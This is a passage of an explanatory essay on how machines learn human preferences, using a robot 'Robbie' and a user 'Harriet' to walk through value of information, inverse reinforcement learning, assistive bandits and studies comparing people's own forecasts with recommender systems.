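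*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that allows for some of a person's behaviour being uninformative. Someone showing the robot how to carry coffee might take care to avoid a laptop but pay no attention to how close the mug comes to a person. The robot looks for signs of such inattention in her demonstrations. It keeps what it has learned about the laptop, discards what it thought it had learned about distance from people, and assumes that she doesn't care about irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table. It then shows her pairs of movements and asks which she prefers, telling her which feature to focus on. In simulations, correcting the robot's starting beliefs in this way improved on the standard method by up to 30.8 percent when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, correcting the beliefs and telling people which feature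 to focus on each helped the robot learn what they wanted, and combining the two helped more.

This robot picks the question that will most reduce its uncertainty about her preferences, rather than the one that will most improve a particular decision. In the ice-cream shop, a taste of durian provides one bit of information and the genetic test only 0.28 bits, yet the test is more than half as valuable. If durian were worth either 10 or 6, the taste would still provide one bit but would have no value. Reducing uncertainty still makes sense for a robot that will use what it learns in many later tasks and can't predict which details will matter.

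Merker and colleagues assume that the person knows what she wants once she pays attention to it. Robbie could borrow their idea by ignoring Harriet's past refusals of durian, since she made them before she had tasted it. But asking her to focus harder on durian wouldn't help. The system would need to be able to suggest that she taste it, as well as ask her questions.

### When the numbers mislead

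Value of information works less well for computational preference uncertainty. Standard probability theory assumes that people have already worked out everything that follows from what they know, so a Go player who knows the rules has nothing left to learn about which position she prefers. Ten more minutes of thought would have no value in theory, but in practice they might change her move. Robbie could treat thinking as a kind of experiment and estimate its value from how often extra thought has changed similar decisions, but making that estimate also takes time. Deciding what to ask can be slow for the same reason. Boutilier's program needed more than three hours of preparation for a problem with four outcomes and six possible decisions, and its rough estimates sometimes led it to ask nonsensical questions.

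A calculation can also leave out an outcome that matters. Suppose Harriet has a 1 percent chance of a severe allergic reaction to durian, worth −5,000, and Robbie hasn't thought of this. Including it lowers the expected value of buying durian from 8 to about −42. If a spoonful is enough to cause the reaction, the free taste that seemed to be worth 41.5 leaves her with an expected value of about −1, which is worse than buying vanilla. Robbie would never suggest an allergy test based on his original calculation, because no test result could change the probability of an outcome it leaves out.

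Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2010) address one version of this problem, in which people care about features that the designers didn't define. Harriet might want an ice cream that isn't "too cheesy", and Robbie would need to learn what she means. Their system learns just enough of the definition to make a good decision. This helps when Harriet can tell Robbie that a feature is missing, but she can't warn it about an allergy she doesn't know she has. Robbie could set aside some probability for "something else", but would still have to guess how bad that might be.

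The starting probabilities can be wrong too. Suppose Robbie takes them from people who bought durian ice cream, 70 percent of whom liked it. Harriet never buys durian, and perhaps only 30 percent of people like her would enjoy it. Robbie expects durian to be worth 44 and buys it, but its expected value for Harriet is −28. Robbie also values a taste at only 24.9. By the correct odds, a taste would be worth 58.1 because it would usually prevent a bad purchase. Because Robbie undervalues the taste, Robbie is less likely to pay for it.

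Harriet's starting probabilities can be too pessimistic, and such mistakes tend to last, as in the model by Delaney and colleagues. If she thinks she has a 5 percent chance of liking durian, she should try it only if she expects to visit the shop at least 17 times. If she gives it no chance, no number of visits would justify trying it. Bayes' rule would also keep her probability at zero whatever evidence she saw, although a real person who enjoyed a piece in a fruit salad would presumably change her mind. Robbie should therefore never give any possible taste a probability of zero, however sure Harriet sounds.

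Starting at 50 percent for everything is also a claim about Harriet, so it isn't neutral. Robbie could avoid probabilities altogether by using minimax regret, as Boutilier and colleagues do in their 2010 work. For each option, it would work out the furthest that option could fall short of the best one, then choose the option with the smallest such shortfall. Buying durian could leave Harriet 83 points worse off than buying vanilla, while buying vanilla could leave her 97 points worse off than buying durian, so Robbie would choose durian. But it would make the same choice even if it had excellent evidence that her chance of liking durian was only 5 percent, which would give durian an expected value of −73.

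## Learning from a person who is still learning what they like

Harriet gets tired of answering questions, and she doesn't know the answers to some of them. Robbie could instead watch what she chooses and infer what she is trying to achieve, which computer scientists call **inverse reinforcement learning**. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine receives rewards and learns which actions earn the most. In inverse reinforcement learning, it observes someone else's actions and infers the rewards that would explain them.

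Actions never fully determine those rewards. Adding five points to every film Harriet might watch would change none of her choices, so Robbie can learn at most how much better one film is than another. To learn even that, researchers usually assume that a person already knows what she likes and picks the best option, apart from occasional random slips. Under that assumption, whatever she picks most often is what she likes most. But someone who is still finding out what she likes will also pick things she turns out to dislike.

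### Seven evenings of films

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of a film recommendation system whose user tries several genres before deciding that she enjoys thrillers most. Say that Harriet chooses these films in one week:

musical, musical, western, musical, western, thriller, thriller

Robbie might assume that she knows her favourite genre, picks it 80 percent of the time and picks each of the others 10 percent of the time by mistake. If musicals are her favourite, the probability of this week's choices is 0.8³ × 0.1⁴. If her favourite is either westerns or thrillers, the probability is 0.8² × 0.1⁵, which is an eighth as large. If Robbie starts out treating the three genres as equally likely to be her favourite, Robbie ends up 80 percent sure that she likes musicals best.

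Now suppose Harriet is new to all three genres. If she enjoyed last night's film, she watches the same genre again, and if she didn't, she switches to one of the others at random. Robbie can infer from her second musical that she enjoyed the first, and from her move to a western that she didn't enjoy the second. By the end of the week, Robbie can tell that she enjoyed one musical out of three, neither western, and the first thriller. If Robbie initially considered every rate of enjoyment equally likely, Robbie should now expect her to enjoy 67 percent of thrillers, 40 percent of musicals and 25 percent of westerns.

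Both calculations use Bayes' rule correctly on the same seven choices. They reach opposite conclusions because they start from different assumptions about how Harriet chooses.

### When the machine decides what to try

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study a machine that helps someone who is learning what she likes. This is the work Russell cites for his claim that such a person causes no particular problems. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, each with an unknown average payout. A player has to divide her turns between trying machines to find out how well they pay and playing the one that looks best so far. Researchers score her by her **regret**, the reward lost by not having chosen the best option from the start:

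regret after T turns = T × (average reward of the best option) − (sum of the average rewards of the options chosen)

In the assistive version, each turn has three steps:

1. Harriet asks for an option, based on what she has tried and how much she enjoyed it.
2. Robbie sees her request and decides which option she actually gets.
3. Harriet finds out how much she enjoys it. Robbie doesn't.

If Harriet already knows her tastes but sometimes asks for the wrong thing, Robbie can give her whatever she has asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, however many turns they take. If she is still learning her tastes, then whatever strategy she uses, her expected regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of turns for some sets of payouts. Robbie can't improve on that rate by helping her, because it has no more information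 about the payouts than she does.

Giving a learner whatever she has asked for most often can also fail badly. Suppose an ice cream is worth 1 to Harriet if she enjoys it and 0 if she doesn't, and she would enjoy four durian ice creams out of five, because the fruit varies. She knows that vanilla is always worth 0.5. She tries durian first, then always asks for the flavour with the better average so far. There is a one in five chance that her first durian is bad. If it is, her average for durian is 0, so she asks for vanilla, and Robbie, which follows her latest request when there is a tie, serves vanilla from then on. She never gets another durian, so her average for it stays at 0, and each visit is worth 0.3 less to her, on average, than if she had durian.

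The same thing happens in the model by Delaney and colleagues, where people never buy what they wrongly expect to dislike. Unlike random slips, which cancel out over time, Harriet's mistake persists because it stops her from getting the evidence that would correct it.

Robbie can get her out of the trap by scheduling some exploration. It might serve durian on visits 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, whatever she asks for, and serve her most common request on all other visits. If the durians on visits 4 and 9 are good, she has enjoyed two of her three durians and starts asking for it on visit 10. By visit 16, she has asked for durian as often as vanilla, and Robbie begins to serve it regularly. The scheduled visits make up 10 percent of the first 100 visits but only 1 percent of the first 10,000, so they eventually have little effect on her average enjoyment.

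Chan and colleagues prove that a schedule like this brings the average regret per turn down to zero in the long run, provided that Harriet is always most likely to ask for the option with the best average so far. Robbie never needs to know whether she enjoyed anything. But the proof doesn't cover how long this takes or whether Harriet has agreed to get durian when she orders vanilla.

### Why a worse learner can be easier to help

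Harriet's habit of asking for the same kind of film after one she enjoys, and switching after one she doesn't, is a poor way to learn. However well she knows thrillers, one bad thriller sends her back to musicals or westerns, so her regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of evenings. But the habit makes her very easy to help. If she either enjoys a film or doesn't, with nothing in between, Robbie can tell from her next request whether she enjoyed the last one. Robbie can then choose as well as if it had felt her enjoyment directly, and Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can match the lowest regret possible for any learner.

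They also tested this in simulations with four options and 50 turns, where always choosing the best option would earn about 40 points on average. They trained one robot for each kind of simulated person, and another for a person who already knows her preferences but occasionally chooses at random. The table shows how much each robot's help changed the total reward.

| How the simulated person chose | Robot trained for that kind of person | Robot trained for someone who already knows |
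|---|---|---|
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks the best average so far, with some random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Favours options she is unsure about, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Picks each option as often as she thinks it likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Plans her exploration almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the robot's help, the person who repeats a choice that just paid off had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the near-perfect planner without help. That planner gained nothing from a robot whose training was only approximate. In four cases out of five, a robot that wrongly assumed the person knew her own tastes left her worse off than having no help.

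The information in a person's requests limits how much any robot can help. For a robot to pick the wrong option out of N no more than a fraction f of the time, the requests must contain at least (1 − f) × log₂N − 1 bits of information about which option is best. For four options and a 10 percent error rate, that is 0.8 bits. Across 12 simulated strategies, the more informative the person's first five requests were, the lower the pair's regret, with a correlation of −0.82. Simulated people with less random strategies were generally easier to help.

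Chan and colleagues also tried a version in which the robot goes first each turn and either picks an option or lets the person pick. It can then see her choices only by giving up turns. The trained robots settled into three phases:

- **Explore:** the robot tries every option evenly, so that the person finds out how much she likes each.
- **Observe:** it lets her choose, and works out from this which option she likes best.
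- **Exploit:** it picks that option for the remaining turns.

Robots trained to help someone who already knows her preferences did not explore. In the ice-cream shop, exploring would mean that Robbie serves Harriet several scoops of each flavour before paying any attention to what she orders.

Russell's claim that both can learn at once is therefore right in this model, but only if Robbie takes into account that Harriet is learning. For three of the five kinds of learner, a simulated observer that ignored this had a worse estimate of the rewards after watching five choices than before it started. Robbie also needs a reasonable idea of how Harriet learns. The robot trained for near-perfect planners made things worse for everyone except the person who favours options she is unsure about, while the robot trained for people who pick the best average so far helped all four kinds of imperfect learner.

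### Watching without helping

Most systems that learn from people's choices can't decide what those people try. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021) describes a milder case, in which the system suggests options and the user accepts or rejects them but doesn't reveal how much she enjoyed the ones she accepted.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study the harder case, in which Robbie only watches, and ask what it can learn from two kinds of learner.

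The first is a learner whose average regret vanishes. Her total regret after T choices is at most f(T), where f(T) ÷ T shrinks towards zero. If f(T) is √T, for example, she loses at most 100 points over 10,000 choices, or a hundredth of a point per choice. Robbie can find her best option by assuming each time that it is whatever she chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, acting on these guesses would cost at most

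1 + f(T)

in total, because Robbie repeats her choices one step late. If her best option depends on the situation, such as whether she is alone or with friends, Robbie can remember her last choice in each situation. The limit is then the number of situations plus f(T).

But Robbie can't always learn how much Harriet likes each option. If she orders vanilla every time, she may value vanilla at 1 and durian at 0, or value both at 0.5. She has no regret in either case, so Robbie can't tell from her orders how disappointed she would be if the shop ran out of vanilla. His safest estimate is 0.75 for vanilla and 0.25 for durian, which is off by 0.25 in both cases. The error never shrinks, so its total grows in proportion to T. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no prediction method can avoid this growing error for every no-regret learner. They prove the same for predicting how often she would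 pick each option if she chose noisily according to her true preferences.

The proof relies on a Harriet who picks a favourite at once and never tries anything else, so she hardly learns. Someone who explores may reveal much more. When Russell first posed the inverse problem in 1998, he asked whether a machine could infer rewards by watching "during, rather than after, learning". *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) shows that it can if it knows the learner's method. In one such method, the learner adds a bonus to each option's average reward and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as she tries that option more. If Harriet gives up on westerns after only a few, their bonus was still large but didn't make up for how little she enjoyed them. The timing of her choices therefore shows how much less she likes westerns, as well as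 that she likes them less.

Robbie learns more about bad options only if Harriet spends more time on them. Guo and colleagues prove that if she tries an inferior option n times on average, there are cases where any estimate of its value will be off by at least 1 ÷ (16√n) on average. Some kinds of exploration also don't reveal how strong her preferences are. For example, she might pick films at random for 100 evenings and then watch only her favourite genre for the next 900. The random choices don't depend on what she enjoyed, so Robbie learns which genre she likes best but not by how much.

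### What noisy choices add

The other learner in the 2026 work chooses noisily throughout, but her estimates of how much she likes each option converge on the truth. At each step,

chance of choosing an option ∝ e<sup>β × her current estimate of its value</sup>

where a larger β means less noise. Because she keeps choosing every option at least occasionally, her choices show how strongly she likes each one. Robbie counts how often she has picked each option and works backwards:

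value of A − value of B = (1 ÷ β) × ln(share of choices for A ÷ share for B)

If β is 2 and Harriet picks thrillers 60 percent of the time, musicals 30 percent and westerns 10 percent, she values thrillers 0.35 more than musicals, and musicals 0.55 more than westerns. Robbie needs β to infer these gaps, since the same choices would imply gaps twice as large if β were 1.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a limit on the total error of these estimates, counting the worst-estimated option at each step and starting once she has tried everything. With N options, if her own errors add up to no more than about √T, then with probability 1 − ε Robbie's total error is at most on the order of

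√(T × log(NT ÷ ε)) + √T

The first term comes from estimating her beliefs from a limited number of choices, and the second comes from her beliefs being wrong while she learns. If we ignore the logarithm, quadrupling the number of choices halves the average error. A similar result holds when her preferences depend on the situation, with more weight on situations she has often been in.

The hidden constants matter because the limit gets looser as her least common choice gets rarer. In the film example, with a 5 percent chance of failure, the sampling part of the limit is about 1.5 after 1,000 films, though the gap between thrillers and westerns is only 0.9. Robbie's actual sampling error would usually be a few hundredths by then. The proof shows that the method eventually works, but the limit is a poor guide to how many films it takes.

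| What Robbie tries to recover | Learner whose average regret vanishes | Noisy learner whose estimates converge |
|---|---|---|
| Her best option | Total loss at most 1 + f(T) | Would follow from the conjecture below |
| Her eventual chance of choosing each option | Impossible in general | Conjecture: total error of order β√(NT) |
| How much she likes each option | Impossible in general | Total error of order √(T log T), if she learns fast enough |

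The conjecture measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A second conjecture covers preferences that depend on the situation, and gives a limit of β√T multiplied by a polynomial in the numbers of situations and options. Weaker guarantees already follow from the result for strengths. For instance, if every estimate is within 0.1 of the truth, the option that looks best can be at most 0.2 worse than the real best. The conjectures would add a limit that doesn't get looser when she rarely chooses something.

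Before Harriet has finished learning, her choices reflect her beliefs about her tastes, and those beliefs may be false. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) try to recover a learner's current beliefs about how far each option falls short of her favourite. They study learners who choose each option with roughly the probability they assign to its being best, and they assume that the observer can estimate these choice probabilities at each step. The method works while she is still exploring, but once she has nearly settled, very different beliefs produce almost the same behaviour. In one version, estimating her chance of choosing durian as 41 percent when it is 40 shifts durian's inferred score by about 0.03 standard deviations, while estimating it as 1.1 percent when it is 0.1 shifts the score by 0.8. Petriconi and colleagues tested the method only on simulated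 data.

Robbie can learn more if it can change the prices. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer who can add payments to a learner's options can find out how much she values each option relative to the others, provided her average regret shrinks to zero over time. This works even if she starts out knowing no more about her preferences than the observer does. Robbie would keep shifting discounts from the flavours Harriet has been choosing to the others, until every flavour is an equally good deal for her. If vanilla's discount is then 30 cents larger than durian's, she values durian 30 cents more. Raising one discount until she switches wouldn't work, because a learner also reacts to past prices. The impossibility result doesn't apply here because a Harriet who ignored large discounts on durian would build up regret.

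### False beliefs and temptation

Learners eventually correct their mistakes, but some people act on false beliefs for years. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and weaknesses together. In one example, someone takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian café. She may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. Or she may have wanted the café and taken the long route to avoid a tempting doughnut shop. The program gives each explanation a probability instead of assuming that she got what she wanted.

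To model temptation, Evans and colleagues divide the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth $55 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days, because their values now are $3.44 and $3.23. Someone who discounts this way can plan to eat at a café and still give in when she passes a doughnut shop, so counting how often she eats at each may give the wrong idea of what she values.

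Their program could attribute Harriet's refusal of durian to a false belief that she would dislike it. But even after a hundred refusals, Robbie couldn't tell this belief from a dislike based on experience without other evidence, such as whether she has ever eaten any.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, separate goals from beliefs in a different way. They imagine a person who wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly and chooses between two clips of it moving. She prefers the clip in which it moves away from the treasure, because she wrongly thinks that leaving the left edge of the grid will bring it out on the right. A machine that assumes she understands the grid will infer that she likes the left side. Marklund and Van Roy instead score each clip as

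rewards during the clip + what she expects to follow

and estimate both parts from her choices. They prove that, under certain conditions, this recovers her goal even if her expectations are wrong. It wouldn't help if she were wrong about how much she would enjoy the treasure, because the method takes her own rewards as correct.

### What a gamble gives away

Being unsure can make a person's choices more informative. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor deciding whether to treat someone for a suspected heart attack. If the diagnosis were always certain, every sensible doctor would make the same decisions. But a doctor who treats a patient with a 10 percent chance of a heart attack must think missing one is much worse than treating someone unnecessarily.

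In the ice-cream shop, Harriet's break-even chance of 46 percent for durian similarly reflects how much she minds buying a flavour she hates, compared with missing one she would love. If Robbie sees her buy unfamiliar flavours when she has a 50 percent chance of liking them and refuse them when the chance is 40 percent, it learns roughly how she weighs these mistakes, even though neither of them knows whether she will like the next flavour.

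Laidlaw and Russell prove that Robbie can find her threshold to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (p × ε)

decisions, where p measures how often she faces odds close to the threshold. If her odds are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, 74 decisions are enough to get within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. If she always knows what she will like, p is zero and no number of decisions is enough. They extend the result to people who ignore some of the evidence, though Robbie needs many more decisions if it doesn't know which evidence they ignore.

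All this requires Robbie to know the odds Harriet faces and to assume that she maximises expected utility. If she is overconfident about new flavours, she will buy them even when the odds don't justify it, and Robbie will think she minds a bad ice cream less than she actually does.

### How real people differ

The assumption most likely to fail for durian is that the person's average regret falls to zero over time. Someone who would love durian but never tries it loses the same amount on every visit, so her average regret never falls. Robbie would see her always choose vanilla and conclude that it is her favourite. The noisy learner avoids this problem only because she keeps trying every flavour, which people with a strong aversion to one don't do.

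The learners in these models also know exactly how much they enjoyed each thing. Real people learn from memory, and the cold-water experiment suggests that they may remember an episode by its worst moment and its end. Harriet could then settle on the films with the best endings, even if she enjoyed others more overall. Her tastes may also change as she repeats things. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* models preferences that change on a schedule fixed in advance, and it proves that learning to help has fundamental limits if preferences can respond to earlier turns. People also rarely get to repeat their biggest choices, such as becoming a parent, so they can't learn what they like by trying each option several times.

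Researchers have tested little of this on people. Evans and colleagues showed 50 people an imaginary diner who had eaten at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, and asked which she preferred. Their program gave a 59 percent probability that she preferred the café, and 54 percent of the participants chose it, with a margin of error of 7 points. That result is too close to an even split to show that most people would choose the café. The participants were also judging someone else's preferences, so the study shows that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not whether those inferences are correct.

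Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, had 52 people play six simulated slot machines for 30 turns, with and without suggestions from a program. People playing alone had an average regret of 23 (lower is better), and the best program playing alone had 22. A person and that program together did better than either alone. Another program was only one point worse on its own, but teams that used it were six points worse. People switched to a suggestion on the spot only about once in 30 turns, though suggestions did influence their later choices. A robot that overrides requests, like the one Chan and colleagues describe, avoids this complication, but a real assistant usually can't.

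Pandya and colleagues also found that people explored in different ways. Some tried everything early and then settled down, while others explored at a steady rate, and each group tended to do best with a program that explored as they did. Robbie would therefore need to learn how Harriet explores as well as what she likes. The programs in this experiment had an easier task than Robbie's, because they could see how many points each play earned. The players also didn't have to find out whether they liked points, only how many each machine gave.

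## Whether machines with behavioural data predict better than the person

Russell's second claim is that Robbie may know Harriet's preference better than she does. His example uses genes, but existing systems that predict what people will like mostly use records of behaviour, such as ratings, purchases and clicks. Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt of Netflix reported in 2015 that its recommender influenced about 80 percent of the hours people streamed. That influence doesn't show that the recommender predicts people's preferences better than they can themselves. Many of the studies in which a computer beat "humans" compared it with the person's friends or with strangers.

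### What Robbie has to beat

Testing the claim requires choosing what to predict. Robbie could predict how much Harriet will enjoy something, whether she will choose it, or whether she would approve of it after careful thought. She may choose the crisps, enjoy them and still wish Robbie hadn't bought any. A forecast can also predict one of these outcomes well and another badly. In the study by Moeck and colleagues, people's forecasts for the coming week predicted their average feelings from moment to moment, but did not significantly predict how they rated the week once it was over. A programming error had reduced the number of responses, which may explain the difference.

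The test also needs to compare Robbie's prediction with Harriet's own forecast of the same thing. If Robbie predicts her tastes better than her sister does, her sister may be a poor judge, and Harriet might still predict them better than either.

Neither Robbie nor Harriet can be right every time, because people's answers vary. Suppose Harriet rates many films twice. Each rating combines her stable opinion of the film with some noise, perhaps because she was tired or in a generous mood. Let her ratings have a variance of 1, with 0.7 coming from her stable opinions and 0.3 from noise. Her two ratings of a film have only the stable part in common, so they correlate at 0.7. If a machine knew her stable opinions exactly, its correlation with a single rating would be

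0.7 ÷ (√0.7 × √1) = √0.7 ≈ 0.84

This is the **noise ceiling**, the best accuracy a machine can reach by predicting only the stable part of a person's preferences, given that the person's own answers vary. A machine that scores 0.6 has therefore done better than it seems, since a perfect score was not possible. Robbie could score above 0.84 if it also had data on when Harriet was tired, because it could then predict some of the variation in her answers.

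The ceiling on predictive accuracy is higher than 0.7 because a person's earlier rating is itself noisy, so a machine can easily predict the next rating better than an earlier one does. Robbie can do this using only what Harriet has told it. If it averages four of her past ratings of the same film, the average will correlate with her next rating at about 0.80, compared with 0.70 for any single rating.

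### A stranger's report

The best-known evidence against people's own forecasts comes from speed dating. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert and colleagues (2009) studied 25 students who predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute date. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, some women saw a man's profile and photograph, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Each woman then got the other information, so they all went into the date knowing the same things. The women who had relied on the stranger's report made better predictions. In a second experiment, 88 people predicted their reactions to an evaluation by a peer, and those who relied on a stranger's report again predicted better.

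Discover's *In terms of enjoyment other people know you better than you do* reports that 84 percent of the women still thought a profile and photograph would help them more with their next date.

Both groups of women made their own forecasts, so the experiment compared two kinds of information rather than a person with a machine. In the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), Gilbert concludes that knowing how much someone else enjoyed an experience is better than knowing anything about the experience itself. That goes well beyond the evidence, because a photograph and a profile give little idea of what five minutes with someone will be like. A person choosing a film may know more, having seen the trailer, read the book and liked the director's last three films.

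Still, the result is a good reason to expect machines to predict better than the person. Recommender systems have more information than Gilbert's students had, because they collect millions of strangers' reports and give the most weight to strangers whose tastes resemble the user's.

### Harriet against the recommender

*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) makes the comparison that Russell's claim requires. It uses data from MovieLens, a non-commercial website run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, where members rate films from half a star to five stars and see predictions of how they would rate other films. From March 2023 to May 2024, the site's homepage also asked members about films they might not have seen. According to *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024), each member saw eight films at a time: three from a broad list,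 four from the hundred that the site ranked highest for her, and one recent release. If she hadn't seen a film, she could say how she expected to rate it and how sure she was.

Members made 26,020 of these guesses. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day later and had no record of having seen it before. Chen and colleagues compared these guesses with the site's predictions and with recommenders that they trained on up to 33 million ratings, including everything each member had rated before guessing.

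One of the recommenders uses matrix factorisation, which learns 64 numbers for each member and 64 for each film, and predicts a high rating when the two sets match well. The neighbourhood method bases its prediction on how a member rated the 20 films most similar to the one in question. A combined model uses all the machine forecasts along with facts such as the film's age and genre.

| Forecast | Correlation with later rating | Average error, in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
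|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Neighbourhood method | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens's own prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |
| Film's average rating | 0.25 | 0.86 | 62% |

People predicted their own ratings better than any of the machines did. People's predictions also had almost no overall bias, while MovieLens overestimated their ratings by half a star.

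To explain the result, Chen and colleagues split a rating into four parts:

rating = film's general appeal + member's generosity + personal match + noise

Suppose a film's general appeal is 3.5 stars, Harriet tends to rate films 0.3 lower than other people do, and the film suits her unusually well, which adds 0.8. She watches it on a bad evening, which takes off 0.5, so she gives it 3.5. A machine with millions of ratings can estimate the first two numbers well. It can estimate the 0.8 only from what her past ratings show about her taste. Harriet may know that she loves stories about lighthouses, even if she has never rated one.

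If this explanation is right, people should still have an advantage once we account for the film's and the member's average ratings. Their guesses did correlate more strongly with the part of the rating that these averages didn't explain, at 0.63 compared with 0.47 for the best machine.

People had a much smaller lead over the trained recommenders at ranking their own films, which is what they need to do when choosing between them. The lead was 5 to 8 percentage points, and with only 77 members in this comparison, it could have arisen by chance. When Chen and colleagues measured each rating relative to the member's own average, members' guesses correlated with their later ratings at 0.50 and the combined model's predictions at 0.48. Harriet therefore seems to have more of an advantage in predicting how much she will like a film than in predicting which of two films she will like more.

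Machines did best when they had the most data. In 238 cases, MovieLens members said they hadn't seen a film that they had rated at least a month earlier, and typically about four years earlier. These were mostly popular older films, and the members had typically rated nearly 2,000 others. Their guesses correlated at 0.67 with their old ratings, while the machines scored between 0.69 and 0.73. The old rating may have helped MovieLens's own predictions, but the models that Chen and colleagues trained did not use it. For the third of films in the main sample with the fewest ratings, people scored 0.65 and matrix factorisation 0.41.

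A longer delay between guess and rating also seemed to favour the machines. Among the 27 members with enough films rated at least three months after their guesses, the neighbourhood method ordered 73 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 56 percent for the members themselves. The group is small, but people's guesses may depend partly on a mood that has passed by the time they watch the film.

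### What the guess adds

Robbie can combine Harriet's guess with its own prediction. When Chen and colleagues added members' guesses to all the information the machines had, the share of the variation in ratings that they could predict rose from 34 to 51 percent, and the average squared error fell by 26 percent. Adding the machines' information to the guesses helped much less, by an amount too small to distinguish from zero.

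Robbie can't get the same benefit by learning how Harriet's guesses usually differ from its own. Chen and colleagues tried to predict MovieLens members' ratings from the members' earlier guesses about other films, giving more weight to similar films, and found no clear improvement. The members' knowledge was mostly specific to each film. Robbie therefore has to keep asking, which is a problem if people ignore as many questions as the MovieLens members did (98.8 percent).

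Members' stated certainty about their guesses added little information. They were surest about films they expected to love or hate, so high certainty mostly duplicated information already in the guess. Among members who made the same guess, the surest were also more likely to have overestimated their rating.

If members had copied the site's predictions, their guesses would already contain the machine's information, but there is little sign that they did. In the later data, their guesses matched the site's prediction to the nearest half star 15 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. However, *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) found that recommendations move uncertain members' expectations towards the site's prediction.

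The films that people avoid are a bigger problem. Members later rated about 10 percent of the films they expected to give five stars, but only 0.6 percent of those they expected to give one. If someone wrongly expected to dislike westerns, the data would therefore rarely show it. Chen and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of guesses that seldom led to a rating, and people's predictions were still more accurate than the machine's. This correction assumes that members who watched an unpromising film were similar to those who made the same guess and stayed away. But those who watched may have done so because a friend had told them something that changed their minds.

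The few members who went ahead anyway were mostly right. They gave an average of 0.7 stars to films they had expected to give half a star. This is some evidence against the idea that people are often wrong about which films they would like. However, MovieLens can't check whether members watched a film before rating it, so some of these ratings may just repeat the opinion they already had.

Film enthusiasts are also unusually well prepared, because they have watched hundreds of films and have practice at judging new ones from a title and a poster. Harriet has eaten many fruits, but durian resembles them less than most new films resemble old ones. Chen and colleagues tested only standard recommenders. Newer systems, including ones that use large language models, could draw on reviews and plot summaries as well as ratings.

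### Forecasting what she will do

People are worse at predicting their own conduct than at predicting their ratings of films. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), by the same team, reviews studies of the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take. In the original studies, people imagined carrying out their plan and ignored how similar plans had gone. Observers who knew about the task drew more on past experience and expected it to take longer. Other people also predict students' exam scores better than the students do, because they pay more attention to past results and less to hopes.

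Harriet may therefore know that she will enjoy learning the piano but be wrong that she will practise every day. Robbie could predict from her unused gym membership that she won't, without any special insight into her tastes. Outsiders are not always more realistic, though. On an online prediction market where people bet on whether others would reach goals they had set themselves, prices also overestimated the chance of success, and most of the correction came late and from the person whose goal it was.

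This matters for how Robbie interprets a failed forecast. If Harriet says she wants to play the piano and then doesn't practise, she may have been wrong about her preferences, but she may equally have been right about them and wrong about her willpower.

### Beating her friends

The most widely quoted results in this field compare a machine's predictions with those of people who know the person. In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) asked who could best predict which jokes someone would find funny. According to *It's No Joke*, the team used 33 jokes and recruited 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends. The recommender system did better than strangers, friends and family. Nobody asked people to predict their own reactions, which would be hard to do fairly because describing a joke in enough detail usually means telling it.

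Wu Youyou and two colleagues made a similar comparison for personality in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015). They used data on 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-question personality questionnaire. A computer model predicted the volunteers' scores from the Facebook pages they had liked, with a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.49 for their friends' judgments. According to Stanford University (2015), the model needed 10 likes to beat a colleague, 70 to beat a friend or flatmate, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse.

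The friends were at a disadvantage because they judged personality with a questionnaire of only 10 questions. More importantly, accuracy was measured against the volunteers' own answers, so the model could not have been more accurate than the volunteers themselves. It predicted what people would say about themselves better than their friends did, but this doesn't show that it could reveal anything they didn't already know.

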